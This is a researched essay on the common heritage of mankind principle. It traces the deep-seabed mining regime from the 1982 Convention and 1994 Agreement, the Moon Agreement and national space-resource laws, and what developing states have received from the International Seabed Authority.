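The argument that miners own the nodules they collect comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that God gave the earth to all people in common, but that each person owns his own labour. When someone gathers acorns or kills a deer, he mixes his labour with the thing and makes it his. He does not need everybody's consent, because people would have starved waiting for it. The taking is fair as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others and lets nothing spoil. One of Locke's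 examples is a fish caught in the ocean, "that great and still remaining common of mankind". On this view, a mining company owes the rest of the world nothing for its nodules, and the world still gains because it has more metal. Malone made a similar point without appealing to philosophy when he said that the minerals would not be available without the miners who had invested in finding them.

The idea that people own what they take from a commons is older than Locke. In *Customary International Law*, Goldie quotes a passage in which a slave tells a fisherman that whatever is in the common sea is common property. The fisherman agrees about the sea but replies, "But what my net and hooks have taken is absolutely my own."

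The Lockean argument is a weaker case against the 1982 regime than it seems, because the Convention already gave a licensed miner ownership of the nodules it lifted. Lockeans can still object to the licence requirement and the charge on the metal. Miners also wanted years of exclusive use of a site, which they needed to recover their costs. Fishermen own their catch but have no such right to keep other boats away. Goldie rejects the narrow view that a miner has no title until the nodules are in its gear, and thinks lawyers have carried it over from fishing without good reason. Even so, a right to exclude others from tens of thousands of square kilometres is worth little unless other states respect it, so the miner still needs an agreement among states.

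Locke also made an exception for land left common "by compact", as in the English commons of his day, which nobody may enclose without the consent of the other commoners. Whether the seabed was common in this way depends on what states did in 1970. De Soto held that the General Assembly had barred appropriation, and if he was right, Locke's exception applies and the companies needed permission. Ratiner said the United States had voted for the phrase "common heritage of mankind" only to start negotiations, on the understanding that a treaty would define it later, which would mean there was no compact yet. Neither reading weakens the Lockean objection to the forced sale of technology, because the machines, unlike the nodules, were made by people.

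### The vote, and mining without the treaty

Industrial states split three ways when the conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, though those three did so mostly for reasons unconnected with mining. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), most of the industrial countries of Western Europe abstained along with the Eastern bloc, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour.

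On 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In a statement also held by the Reagan Library, he said that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output and paid more than 60 per cent of contributions to the UN. He conceded that markets did not yet justify seabed mining and that nobody knew when they would. The United States was therefore rejecting terms for an industry that did not exist, which suggests that precedent and control mattered to Reagan at least as much as the metal itself. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the president of the conference, gave a similar explanation when he told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that the "pragmatic" conservatives in the administration had lost to the "ideological" ones. In December the British government told Parliament that it could not join a seabed regime "on the present terms" (Hansard,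 1982).

Industrial states that refused the treaty risked losing the navigation rights it gave them, because governments had negotiated it as a package. Those rights included passage for their navies through straits such as Gibraltar and Hormuz. In return, as the Multinational Monitor (1981) explained, the Group of 77 got a share in the seabed. De Soto said that a state could not pick the parts it liked. Reagan did roughly that in March 1983, when he announced that the United States would follow the navigation rules as existing law without joining the treaty.

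The United States already had its own seabed mining law. President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, before the change of administration. Under the Act, which the US government has recently revived, a federal agency issues licences to explore the deep seabed and permits to mine it. Congress disclaimed sovereignty and ownership over the ocean floor and barred commercial mining before 1988. It also noted that the United States had voted for the 1970 Declaration and had expected a treaty to define the common heritage principle in law.

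The Act even contained a small version of benefit-sharing. Miners were to pay a tax of 0.75 per cent of the value of their metal into a fund, which the government could use to pay other countries if it joined a seabed treaty within ten years. A mine selling $400 million of metal a year would have paid $3 million a year, compared with $20 million a year in its first ten years under the simpler scheme in the Convention.

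West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan and the Soviet Union in 1982 and Italy in 1985. The Western governments also agreed not to license overlapping sites, first in September 1982 and then, with more members, in August 1984. Diplomats called this arrangement the "mini-treaty". The governments based it on the freedom of the high seas. Brown, in *Freedom of the High Seas Versus the Common Heritage of Mankind*, contrasts this claim with the Group of 77's position that the national laws were illegal because the seabed was already the common heritage of mankind. Goldie recorded the Nigerian delegation's statement at the signing of the Convention that no national law or mini-treaty could give a miner "good title". Beesley wondered how believers in the free market had produced what he called a cartel.

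The practical objections were probably more damaging. De Soto doubted that any sensible bank would lend to a mine outside the Convention. McCloskey, who had potential seabed miners in his district, imagined protesters on sailboats or even surfboards blocking a mining ship that moved at one knot. Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, concluded that the United States was wrong in law and that its companies could not mine profitably without international recognition. No company mined commercially under these laws in the 1980s, but metal prices were too low for anyone to mine, so the laws were never properly tested.

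### What governments changed in 1994

By the end of 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force on 16 November 1994. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and without the industrial states they would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise themselves. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990 to find terms that everyone could accept. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The preamble to the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reaffirms that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and also mentions "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches".

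The 1994 Agreement changed much of Part XI, although governments called it an agreement on implementing that part. The two texts count as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict. Any state that has joined the Convention since then has accepted both.

| Subject | 1982 rule | Result in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the Area | Common heritage; no appropriation | Survived |
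| Technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise | Deleted; a duty to cooperate remains |
| Capital for the Enterprise | Loans and guarantees from all members | Deleted |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | Deleted; trade rules on subsidies apply |
| Payments by miners | Fixed annual fee and fixed rates | Deleted; the Authority sets rates in line with mining on land |
| Help for land-based producers | Compensation or other assistance | Weakened; a fund from miners' payments and voluntary gifts |
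| Voting | Majorities of the whole Council | Weakened; groups of states can block |
| Review Conference | Could amend the regime after deadlock | Deleted |
| Reserved areas | Half of each application | Survived, with new rights for the company |
| Benefit-sharing | Equitable sharing by the Authority | Survived, with a new financial filter |

The Enterprise still exists in law, but the Authority's secretariat performs its functions until the Council decides that the Enterprise should operate independently. Its first mines must be joint ventures, a requirement governments adopted in 1994. Engo had predicted in 1982 that the Enterprise would find partnerships more profitable than working alone. A partner would also bring capital and equipment, which the Enterprise now has no other assured way to get. If the Enterprise or a developing state cannot get technology on the open market or through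 a joint venture, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help. The governments must cooperate "fully and effectively", but companies do not have to sell their technology.

A company still has to survey and give up a reserved area, but it now has the right of first refusal if the Enterprise wants a partner there. The company may also apply for the site if the Enterprise has not done so within fifteen years of becoming independent or of the site being reserved, whichever is later. In that case, the company must offer the Enterprise a place in a joint venture.

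The new voting rules divide the Council into four chambers, one each for the four large consumers, the four largest investors, the four major exporters, and the developing states elected for their special interests or to balance the regions. A decision that needs a two-thirds majority fails if most members of any chamber oppose it, so three investing states can block it. The consumers' chamber must include the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, if that state wants the seat, so the United States can take a permanent place by joining. The new rules also slightly reduced companies' protection. In 1982 a single Council member other than the sponsor could save a company's application by refusing to join a consensus against it. Since 1994 the Council has been able to reject an application by a two-thirds vote, as long as most members of every chamber agree.

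Some of the power to bind a state against its will survived. An amendment to the seabed rules still takes effect for all members once three quarters of them have ratified it. But the Council must first approve the amendment by consensus, so any Council member can stop it with a formal objection. The Council must still approve the formula for sharing benefits by consensus too. For the formula, the Council and the Assembly must also take account of recommendations from a new Finance Committee, which itself decides by consensus and includes the five largest contributors while the Authority depends on members' contributions. The states that pay most can therefore hold up the formula at two stages.

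### The principle and its terms

Germany joined the Convention in 1994, Italy in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, Britain and Russia in 1997 and Canada in 2003. All of them accepted a text that calls the seabed the common heritage of mankind, so for these states the dispute had been over terms, as the British government had told Parliament in 1982. Their consent is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the principle, which they may have accepted partly because it now required little of them. By 1994 the Cold War was over and commercial mining was still a distant prospect. Industrial states also wanted the rest of the Convention, and staying out would have let others write the first rules for the seabed.

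How much of the principle industrial states accepted depends on whose definition is used. At Berkeley in 1982, de Soto listed what it meant to the Group of 77: peaceful use, benefit for mankind as a whole, joint administration, no appropriation and no sovereignty. The 1994 agreement kept all five but removed the provisions that would have given states without capital or technology the means to mine for themselves. Industrial states were willing to hand over surveyed sites and a share of the proceeds from a mine, but not to finance or equip a competitor or let a majority rewrite the terms.

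The US government signed the 1994 Agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October together with the Convention. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* sets out supporters' view that the Agreement removed Reagan's objections. A passage on the same page goes too far in claiming that a state can now ratify without accepting Part XI, since the Agreement and the Convention bind together. Groves (2007) argues in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* that Reagan would have rejected the revised version too. Bandow, who had worked on the 1981 review, called the treaty unacceptable again in September 1994. In a passage collected by UNCLOS Debate, he pointed out that even the State Department admitted that the institutional outlines of Part XI remained.

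No revision would satisfy some of these critics. UNCLOS Debate quotes one who calls the declaration of a common heritage the treaty's "worst principle", harmful even if nobody ever mines a nodule. This is Goldwin's objection to the principle, and removing the compulsory transfers did not address it. Opponents of the treaty have never needed a majority in the United States, because ratification requires two thirds of the senators voting, so thirty-four can always block it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote either time. In July 2012 the number of senators publicly opposed reached thirty-four.

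## Why have so few states joined the Moon Agreement?

In 1979, while diplomats were still negotiating the seabed rules, the UN General Assembly approved a second treaty built on the common heritage principle, the Moon Agreement. It covers every body in the solar system except the Earth, including Mars and the asteroids. Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and a few others joined, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. Governments eventually revised the seabed rules so that the industrial states that disliked them could accept them, but nobody has revised the Moon Agreement.

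### Article 11

Under article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), the Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind. No state may appropriate the Moon by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. Its surface, subsurface and "natural resources in place" cannot become the property of any state, organisation, company or person, and building a station does not give anyone ownership of the ground under it.

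The agreement's ban on owning resources "in place" may still let a miner own what it has dug up, much as a seabed company owns the nodules it lifts under licence. The ban is also "without prejudice" to a later regime, so the parties could agree to allow more.

The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The first paragraph of article 11 describes this promise as the main expression of the common heritage principle, so on the Moon the principle consisted largely of a promise to negotiate. The article doesn't specify who decides when mining is about to become feasible, or what happens if the negotiations fail.

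The Agreement does list the regime's purposes: orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and sharing. It calls for "an equitable sharing by all States Parties in the benefits derived from those resources". The parties must give "special consideration" to the interests and needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that have helped, directly or indirectly, to explore the Moon.

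Non-contributors can therefore claim benefits based on need, and contributors based on effort. A country that hosted a tracking station for the Apollo landings, as Australia did, could argue that it had contributed indirectly. The equivalent article of UNCLOS gives special consideration only to developing states and peoples not yet independent. The Moon Agreement divides the benefits among its parties, whereas the seabed regime is for the benefit of mankind as a whole.

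The Moon Agreement does not say how much weight to give a country's needs and how much to give its contribution to exploration. Suppose a lunar mine yields $100 million to share among four parties, two that explored the Moon and two poor countries that did not. If the parties reserve 10 per cent for need and the rest for exploration, each poor country gets $5 million. If they reserve 90 per cent for need, each gets $45 million. Both formulas give special consideration to both groups, and a lawyer could defend either as equitable.

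### "Province" and "heritage"

The Moon was already subject to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Its first article requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, and makes exploration and use "the province of all mankind". The second bars national appropriation. The phrase about the province came from the Soviet draft, according to Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*

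Bird's account of the 1966 negotiations suggests that delegates were thinking mainly about knowledge. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador, valued the provision because it would make states publish their findings and give access to countries without space programmes. When some delegations wanted to move it to the preamble, Kassem of the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) objected that it would become merely theoretical there. Deleau of France asked whether "use" could include extracting minerals from the Moon, and the treaty leaves his question unresolved.

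According to the space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz, whom Bird cites, "province" applies to activities, namely exploring and using space, while "heritage" applies to material things. Article 4 of the Moon Agreement makes exploration and use the province of all mankind, and article 11 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind.

A state that extracted ice under the 1967 treaty could plausibly keep the ice and meet its duty by publishing its geological findings. Under the 1979 Moon Agreement, it would owe the other parties a share of the benefits from the ice, on terms still to be agreed. The Soviet Union resisted this change for years. In a 1973 working paper, it argued that all states could use space in common but could not own it jointly.

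### The campaign in the United States

The US delegation had helped to draft the Moon Agreement, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Opposition grew in the United States in the second half of 1979, led by the L5 Society, a group of a few thousand people who wanted humans to settle space. The society was named after a point on the Moon's orbit near which the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed building colonies, largely from lunar ore. It hired the lawyer Leigh Ratiner as its Washington lobbyist, and he soon went on to attack the seabed rules as a member of Reagan's delegation.

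Ratiner and the society argued that "common heritage" would come to mean in space what the Group of 77 wanted it to mean on the ocean floor, including an international authority that poorer states could control with their votes. They also argued that settlers would be unable to own the ground they lived on. In late 1979 Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the State Department not to go ahead with the agreement. A Senate subcommittee held hearings in July 1980, and Carter left office without signing the agreement.

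The most serious objection was that the agreement would discourage investment. Under article 11, the parties negotiate the rules for mining when it is about to become feasible, which would be after someone has spent the money to make it so. Suppose a company has to spend $5 billion to prove that it can mine lunar ice, and the mine would then earn $8 billion after running costs. If the regime later takes 10 per cent, the company keeps $7.2 billion. If it takes 70 per cent, the highest profit share in the 1982 seabed rules, the company keeps $2.4 billion and loses more than half its investment. If the two rates are equally likely, the company can expect to keep $4.8 billion on average, which is less than it would spend, so it doesn't start. A fixed charge of 30 per cent would leave it $5.6 billion and give the other parties $2.4 billion to share. In this example, uncertainty about the charge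 leaves both the company and the other parties worse off, because without a mine there are no profits to share.

The society's campaign can explain only the American decision. The Soviet Union had no lobby for space colonization and had dropped its objections to the text in 1979, but it did not sign either.

### Could states mine in the meantime?

Defenders of the Moon Agreement replied that no article forbids mining before the regime exists. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and a leader of the US negotiating team, had stated on the record that the draft imposed no moratorium.

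The text largely supports this view. Article 8 allows the parties to pursue their activities anywhere on or below the surface. Article 6 lets them collect samples and, during scientific investigations, use lunar materials in quantities that suit their missions, which would probably cover turning ice into water for a crew. Article 11 requires all activities involving resources to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime, which would be an odd rule if no such activities could take place before the regime existed. The General Assembly could also have asked for a pause, as it did in 1969 when it called on states not to exploit the deep seabed until a regime was in place, but the Moon Agreement contains no such request.

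The parties could not easily impose terms on a space power either. Under article 17 of the Moon Agreement, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, whereas under the 1982 seabed rules three quarters of the members could eventually have imposed amendments on the rest.

These answers address the fear of a ban better than the fear of unknown terms. A company could start digging without knowing what it would later owe, and the requirement to act compatibly with equitable sharing might give other parties a claim on ice it had already sold. Its lenders would want to know how large that claim could be.

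### The states that joined, and one that left

The Agreement needed only five ratifications to come into force, which it did on 11 July 1984. In January 2025 the register in the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* listed eleven signatories and seventeen parties. France and India signed but never ratified. None of the five states that have landed a working spacecraft on the Moon (the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan) is a party.

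According to *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* (Bruhns and Haqq-Misra, 2016), spacefaring states stayed out of the agreement mainly because they did not want a strong central authority and did not want to share equitably what they had paid to reach. States also raised both objections to the seabed regime. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra consider the objections so firm that their own plan for settling Mars assumes no successful regime can include either feature.

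But this does not explain why most developing states stayed out too. They had wanted a share of the benefits, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* describes their fear of being left behind as the reason article 11 exists. They probably saw little to gain from joining. No one was about to mine the Moon, the agreement had no formula for sharing the benefits, and it would not bind spacefaring states that stayed out.

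The Moon Agreement also offered the space powers little in return for accepting a duty to share, because the Outer Space Treaty already gave them freedom to explore and use the Moon. By contrast, industrial states accepted the revised seabed regime partly because it came in a package with navigation rights they wanted. The General Assembly could have reconsidered the Moon Agreement's text when the ten-year review fell due in 1994, but it took no action.

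Saudi Arabia has since left the Moon Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect on 5 January 2024, a year after it gave notice. It had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, in July 2022 and probably wanted to avoid conflicting commitments, though this is an inference from the order of events. Australia belongs to both the Agreement and the Accords and has told the UN that it sees no conflict between them.

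### National laws and the Artemis Accords

With no agreed regime, the United States passed its own law, the Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act of 2015, which entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space. As in its seabed mining law of 1980, Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* argues that the Act matters less for its content than as a symptom of a change in who makes space law.

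Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan later did the same. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* adds Italy's space law of June 2025 to the list. The appeal to investors is clear from an estimate, cited in the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice*, that mining the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield a profit of $1.5 trillion. Figures like this deserve the same caution as the 1960s forecasts for nodules. *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?*, a post on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, put robotic mining at least 20 to 25 years away when these laws were new.

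States and scholars disagree about whether such laws comply with the 1967 treaty. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation is meant to prevent rival territorial claims and does not cover exploiting minerals and water. Russia holds that resources remain part of space after extraction, so nobody can own them.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, adopt the American position in this dispute. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They promise to share scientific data but not money or materials, and the preamble omits the Moon Agreement from its list of the space treaties. The Accords are not legally binding, which makes them easy to sign. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

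In a submission to the UN, Belgium, a party to the Moon Agreement, criticised a "club based model" that bypassed benefit-sharing and could raise global tensions. Belgium also signed the Artemis Accords in January 2024. Bird concludes that it may no longer be feasible to fit space resources into the common heritage principle. The Australian Institute's contributors instead expect developing states to press for a share under the 1967 treaty once mining gets close. The number of signatories to the Accords supports Bird's view for now. But signatories also commit to help develop international rules through the UN, so signing does not rule out a benefit-sharing regime later.

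### The UN working group

Those talks are held in a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The group includes states from both sides of the dispute and aims to agree on recommended principles by 2027. Its chair, Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft in September 2026, and on 24 September the group held the first of six meetings planned before the legal subcommittee's session in April 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes the principles as non-binding but as possible foundations for a future law of space resources.

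Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that in October 2025 the members had still not agreed on whether to adopt the Accords' position on appropriation. They also disagree widely on how to share benefits. The United States and China both left the Moon Agreement out of their submissions, and China listed only data and research as benefits to share. Russia, which has never joined the Agreement, praised its approach to sharing but left the details to the working group.

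In 1980, opponents of the Moon Agreement warned that undefined rules would frighten off investors. Concern about investment now supports the case for international rules. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that companies may miss out on investment because there is still no stable legal basis for owning what they extract. Staying out of the treaty did not give the space powers the certainty they wanted, and national laws have supplied only part of it, since other states need not recognise the titles those laws create.

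In the 1979 Moon Agreement, governments promised to share the Moon's benefits but put off deciding how, and the states able to go there did not join. Those states are now helping to write new principles on space resource activities. However, the mandate on the UN space office's (UNOOSA) page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* mentions benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for further work.

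## What have states without mining companies received since 1994?

Unlike the Moon Agreement, the seabed regime has had a working institution for three decades, so anyone can compare its results with what governments promised. The International Seabed Authority (2026) reported 172 members that spring, counting the European Union, and 31 exploration contracts in force: 19 for nodules, 8 for sulphide deposits around hot springs and 4 for metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains. No contractor had begun commercial mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, states without mining companies kept a claim to the Enterprise, reserved areas, money, training and a vote. So far they have received some training, a good deal of data and a vote, though many of them don't use the vote.

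### The Enterprise in 2026

In the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim Director General, describes an organisation of two people, himself and a research assistant, who rely on the Authority's secretariat for some of their administration. In July the Assembly gave the Enterprise $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 together, less than 3 per cent of the Authority's budget. Poland questioned the increase. The $794,500 figure comes from *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

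The Enterprise still has no capital and must start with a joint venture. Charles is trying to negotiate one in which a partner would provide the money and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, while the Enterprise would provide its access to reserved areas. He presented a draft agreement to the contractors at a meeting in Goa in September 2025. Two months later, he met a private company at a conference in Florida, and they are still in talks.

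The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent if it receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise or approves another entity's plan for commercial mining. If a joint venture comes first, the Council must decide whether it accords with "sound commercial principles" and, if it does, order the Enterprise's independence.

Neither UNCLOS nor the 1994 Agreement defines "sound commercial principles." The 1982 statute required the Enterprise to follow them once it was running, and the 1994 Agreement also made them a condition for starting. Governments probably left the phrase vague because any definition would have reopened their quarrel over subsidies, and no application has yet required the Council to define it.

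Suppose a partner spends $2 billion on a mine that earns $240 million a year, a return of 12 per cent. If the Enterprise takes a fifth of the earnings for supplying the site, the partner keeps $192 million and its return falls to 9.6 per cent. A private investor who could get 12 per cent elsewhere would refuse, but a state-owned company that wanted a secure supply of nickel might accept. One could call this venture commercially sound because it needs no subsidy from the members, or unsound because no ordinary investor would join it. On the second reading, the Enterprise could charge very little for its sites.

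Russia and India pointed out in July 2026 that the term had no agreed meaning. Charles suggested borrowing a definition from elsewhere in international law until the members settle on one. His more immediate difficulty is that potential partners don't want to commit while the Authority has no rules for commercial mining. The other route to independence, approval of a rival's mining plan, has also been held up by the lack of those rules.

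### Who uses the reserved areas

Reserved areas are the most tangible benefit developing states kept in 1994, because the sites exist and companies have already surveyed them. A developing state, or a company it sponsors and effectively controls, may apply for one. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, could not have paid for a deep-sea expedition. In 2011 the Council approved exploration contracts in reserved areas for Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, each sponsored by the state in its name. Both are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, based in Canada.

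In September 2025 the Authority received a similar application from Impossible Metals Bahrain, an arm of an American company. The company wants reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the large nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. The Secretary-General learned of the application on 8 September, and Charles replied the next day that the Enterprise had no objection. The Enterprise had a staff of two and could hardly have offered a competing plan. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, has asked the Council to reject the application.

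This is arguably participation. Nauru has a place in the industry that it could not have reached alone, and it can bargain with the company over fees, jobs and training. It also supplies access to a site in return for somebody else's capital, much as the Enterprise hopes to do. If a joint venture between the Enterprise and a foreign company would count as mankind taking part, Nauru's partnership with a foreign company would seem to count as Nauru taking part.

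However, the money, the machines and most of the decisions come from abroad. When a sponsored company takes over a reserved area, other developing states gain nothing extra and the Enterprise has one fewer site. Greenpeace told the Council that The Metals Company's American subsidiary had used data gathered under the Nauru and Tonga contracts to apply for a licence in the United States, outside the treaty. Such applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, almost the size of Austria.

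Much of this disagreement is about the words "effective control", which UNCLOS also leaves undefined. On a regulatory reading, a state controls a company that it has registered and can supervise, so Nauru easily meets the requirement. On an economic reading, whoever owns and finances the company controls it, so a subsidiary of a Canadian firm would probably not meet the requirement. The Council argued over these readings for several sessions. In 2026 it began to make progress by asking who makes the decisions in practice, a test that looks harder for the sponsored companies to meet than registration alone.

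### How the Authority might divide the money

The Authority has no proceeds to share because no mine is in production. Its members have not agreed on a formula for sharing them, although the Finance Committee has been working on one since 2018. Cooper sets out the options in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority. The leading ones start from each country's share of population and then raise the shares of poorer countries. In 2023 the Finance Committee called one of these, the geometric mean formula, a useful starting point.

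In Cooper's figures, payments under this formula are proportional to a country's share of population divided by its income per head. Nigeria accounts for 2.93 per cent of the population in the calculation and has an income of $2,387 per head, while Germany accounts for 1.26 per cent and has $47,639 per head.

- Nigeria: 2.93 ÷ 2,387 = 0.00123
- Germany: 1.26 ÷ 47,639 = 0.0000264

Nigeria's result is about 46 times Germany's. If the Authority divided the money by population alone, Nigeria would get only 2.3 times as much. A floor and a ceiling then adjust the payments. Cooper shows what each country would receive from a notional $250 million a year:

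| Country | Share of population | Income per head | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | $40,775,000 |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | $16,983,862 |
| Nigeria | 2.93% | $2,387 | $9,142,182 |
| Germany | 1.26% | $47,639 | $197,981 |
| Fiji | 0.01% | $5,760 | $28,788 |
| Singapore | 0.09% | $57,679 | $28,788 |

The ceiling reduces India's share from nearly nine times Nigeria's to about four and a half times. Fiji and Singapore both receive the minimum, although Singapore's income per head is ten times Fiji's. Nauru, which has far fewer people than Fiji, would also receive the minimum. That may help explain why it chose to sponsor a company, since even a modest fee from a contractor would be worth more than its share.

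The formula is clearly redistributive, so on paper the developing states have won the old argument over whether "equitable" means in proportion to need or to investment. But the amounts are small, and Nigeria's share comes to about five cents per person. The $250 million is also a high figure for the early years. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work Cooper reports, estimated that one mine would pay the Authority an average of $90 million to $105 million a year. The larger mine that The Metals Company has planned off Mexico might pay $240 million to $285 million at full production. These estimates assume royalties of about 2.5 per cent of the metal's value at first and 7 or 7.5 per cent later. The simpler scheme of 1982 would have charged 5 per cent and then 12 per cent.

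The Authority must also pay its own costs first, and then help developing countries whose mines on land lose business. If one mine paid the Authority $100 million a year, administration would take about $15 million at current costs. Cooper mentions researchers who, purely for illustration, set aside a quarter of revenue for those developing countries, which would be $25 million. Of the remaining $60 million, Nigeria would receive about $2.2 million, Germany $47,500 and Fiji $6,900.

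A quarter of revenue might not be nearly enough to compensate land-based producers. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about an economic study that put land-based mining's losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn in that year. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. These are forecasts for an industry that does not exist, and Oceans North opposes starting it soon. If they are even roughly right, full compensation would leave nothing to share. The Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to work out the compensation, has no members. In July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect them, to the "profound regret" of the African Group.

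### The proposed Common Heritage Fund

Because the payments would be so small, the Authority has also considered spending the money on shared purposes. In July 2025 the Assembly asked for a plan for a Common Heritage Fund, and Cooper's report is the result. The fund could replace direct payments or run alongside them.

Under Cooper's plan, each country would have an allowance calculated from the geometric mean formula and a measure of its vulnerability to outside shocks. The allowance would be an upper limit, and to use it, a government, university or regional organisation would have to propose a project in ocean research, data, training or technology transfer. A separate part of the fund would pay for regional training and research centres, of which the Authority has only two, in China and Egypt.

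Cooper gives two main reasons for a fund. The first is that payments to every government would spread the money too thinly to do much good, as UN officials had already warned in 1971. The second is that future generations also have a claim on the common heritage. A government can spend its payment within a year and leave its successors with neither the minerals nor the money, whereas trained scientists and good data last longer.

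The strongest objection to a fund is that it changes what a member is entitled to. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that campaigns on ocean policy, warned the Assembly that applying for grants could feel very different from receiving revenue that belongs to states by right. Gu (2026), in *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing*, accepts that a fund would make it harder for governments to misuse the money, for instance on armed conflict, but thinks it could reduce the payments states receive and depart from the kind of justice the drafters of UNCLOS intended.

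The numbers support these critics, at least for the smallest states. Cooper would offer each applicant up to $15,000 for help with preparing a proposal. In the single-mine example, Fiji's whole allowance would be about $6,900 unless the vulnerability measure raised it considerably, so the help could cost more than twice as much as the grant. Cooper acknowledges that direct payment would be simpler and cheaper to run.

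Peoples who are not yet independent would be in an even weaker position. Under UNCLOS, the Authority must give them particular consideration, but under Cooper's plan the state that administers them would have to endorse their application, and the grant would count against that state's allowance. New Caledonia, for example, would have to draw on France's allowance, which is likely to be small because France is rich.

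Another promise in UNCLOS depends on the Authority. A coastal state keeps the oil and minerals in its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles but must pay for exploiting them. Under article 82, it pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, 1 per cent of the value in the sixth, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth. A site producing $400 million a year would therefore pay $4 million in its sixth year and $28 million a year from its twelfth. Cooper would also put this money into the fund, in a separate account. Gu reads the treaty as giving the Authority the narrower task of passing the money on to states.

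The members have not chosen between these schemes. Costa Rica, Brazil and others want the Authority to study every option before mining starts. Malawi and Uganda asked for a mechanism that reaches states with no contracts and no companies to sponsor.

### Training, data and votes

Contractors must pay to train people from developing countries. In the year to March 2026, eleven contractors offered 70 new places, ranging from work at sea to master's degrees. That is fewer than one place for every two members of the Authority, but the training transfers skills even if no one mines. The African Group has asked for a study of who benefits and whether the training leaves lasting expertise in the trainees' countries, which suggests that the Authority does not yet know.

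Governments dropped the compulsory sale of technology in 1994, and little has replaced it. The Enterprise held a webinar on the subject in February 2026. The Authority and a UN agency for the least developed countries have completed a study of what marine technology Tanzania needs.

Data may be the most successfully shared benefit so far. The Authority publishes contractors' environmental data in a database called DeepData. One state's use of the data leaves no less for others, whereas each extra claimant makes the cash payments smaller. The quality of the data is uneven, however. Scientists told the Council that contractors sample the sea floor in different ways, which leaves gaps, and the Authority's own experts said many contractors need to explain better how their studies would support an assessment of mining's effects.

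Every member also has a vote in the Assembly, but only 85 of the 172 members sent representatives in July 2026. A member loses its vote if it owes two years' contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. In 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind, and six had never paid anything. The smallest contributors owe 0.01 per cent of the budget, no more than about $1,500 a year, so poverty alone probably does not explain the arrears. Some governments may see little reason to take part in an organisation that has nothing to distribute.

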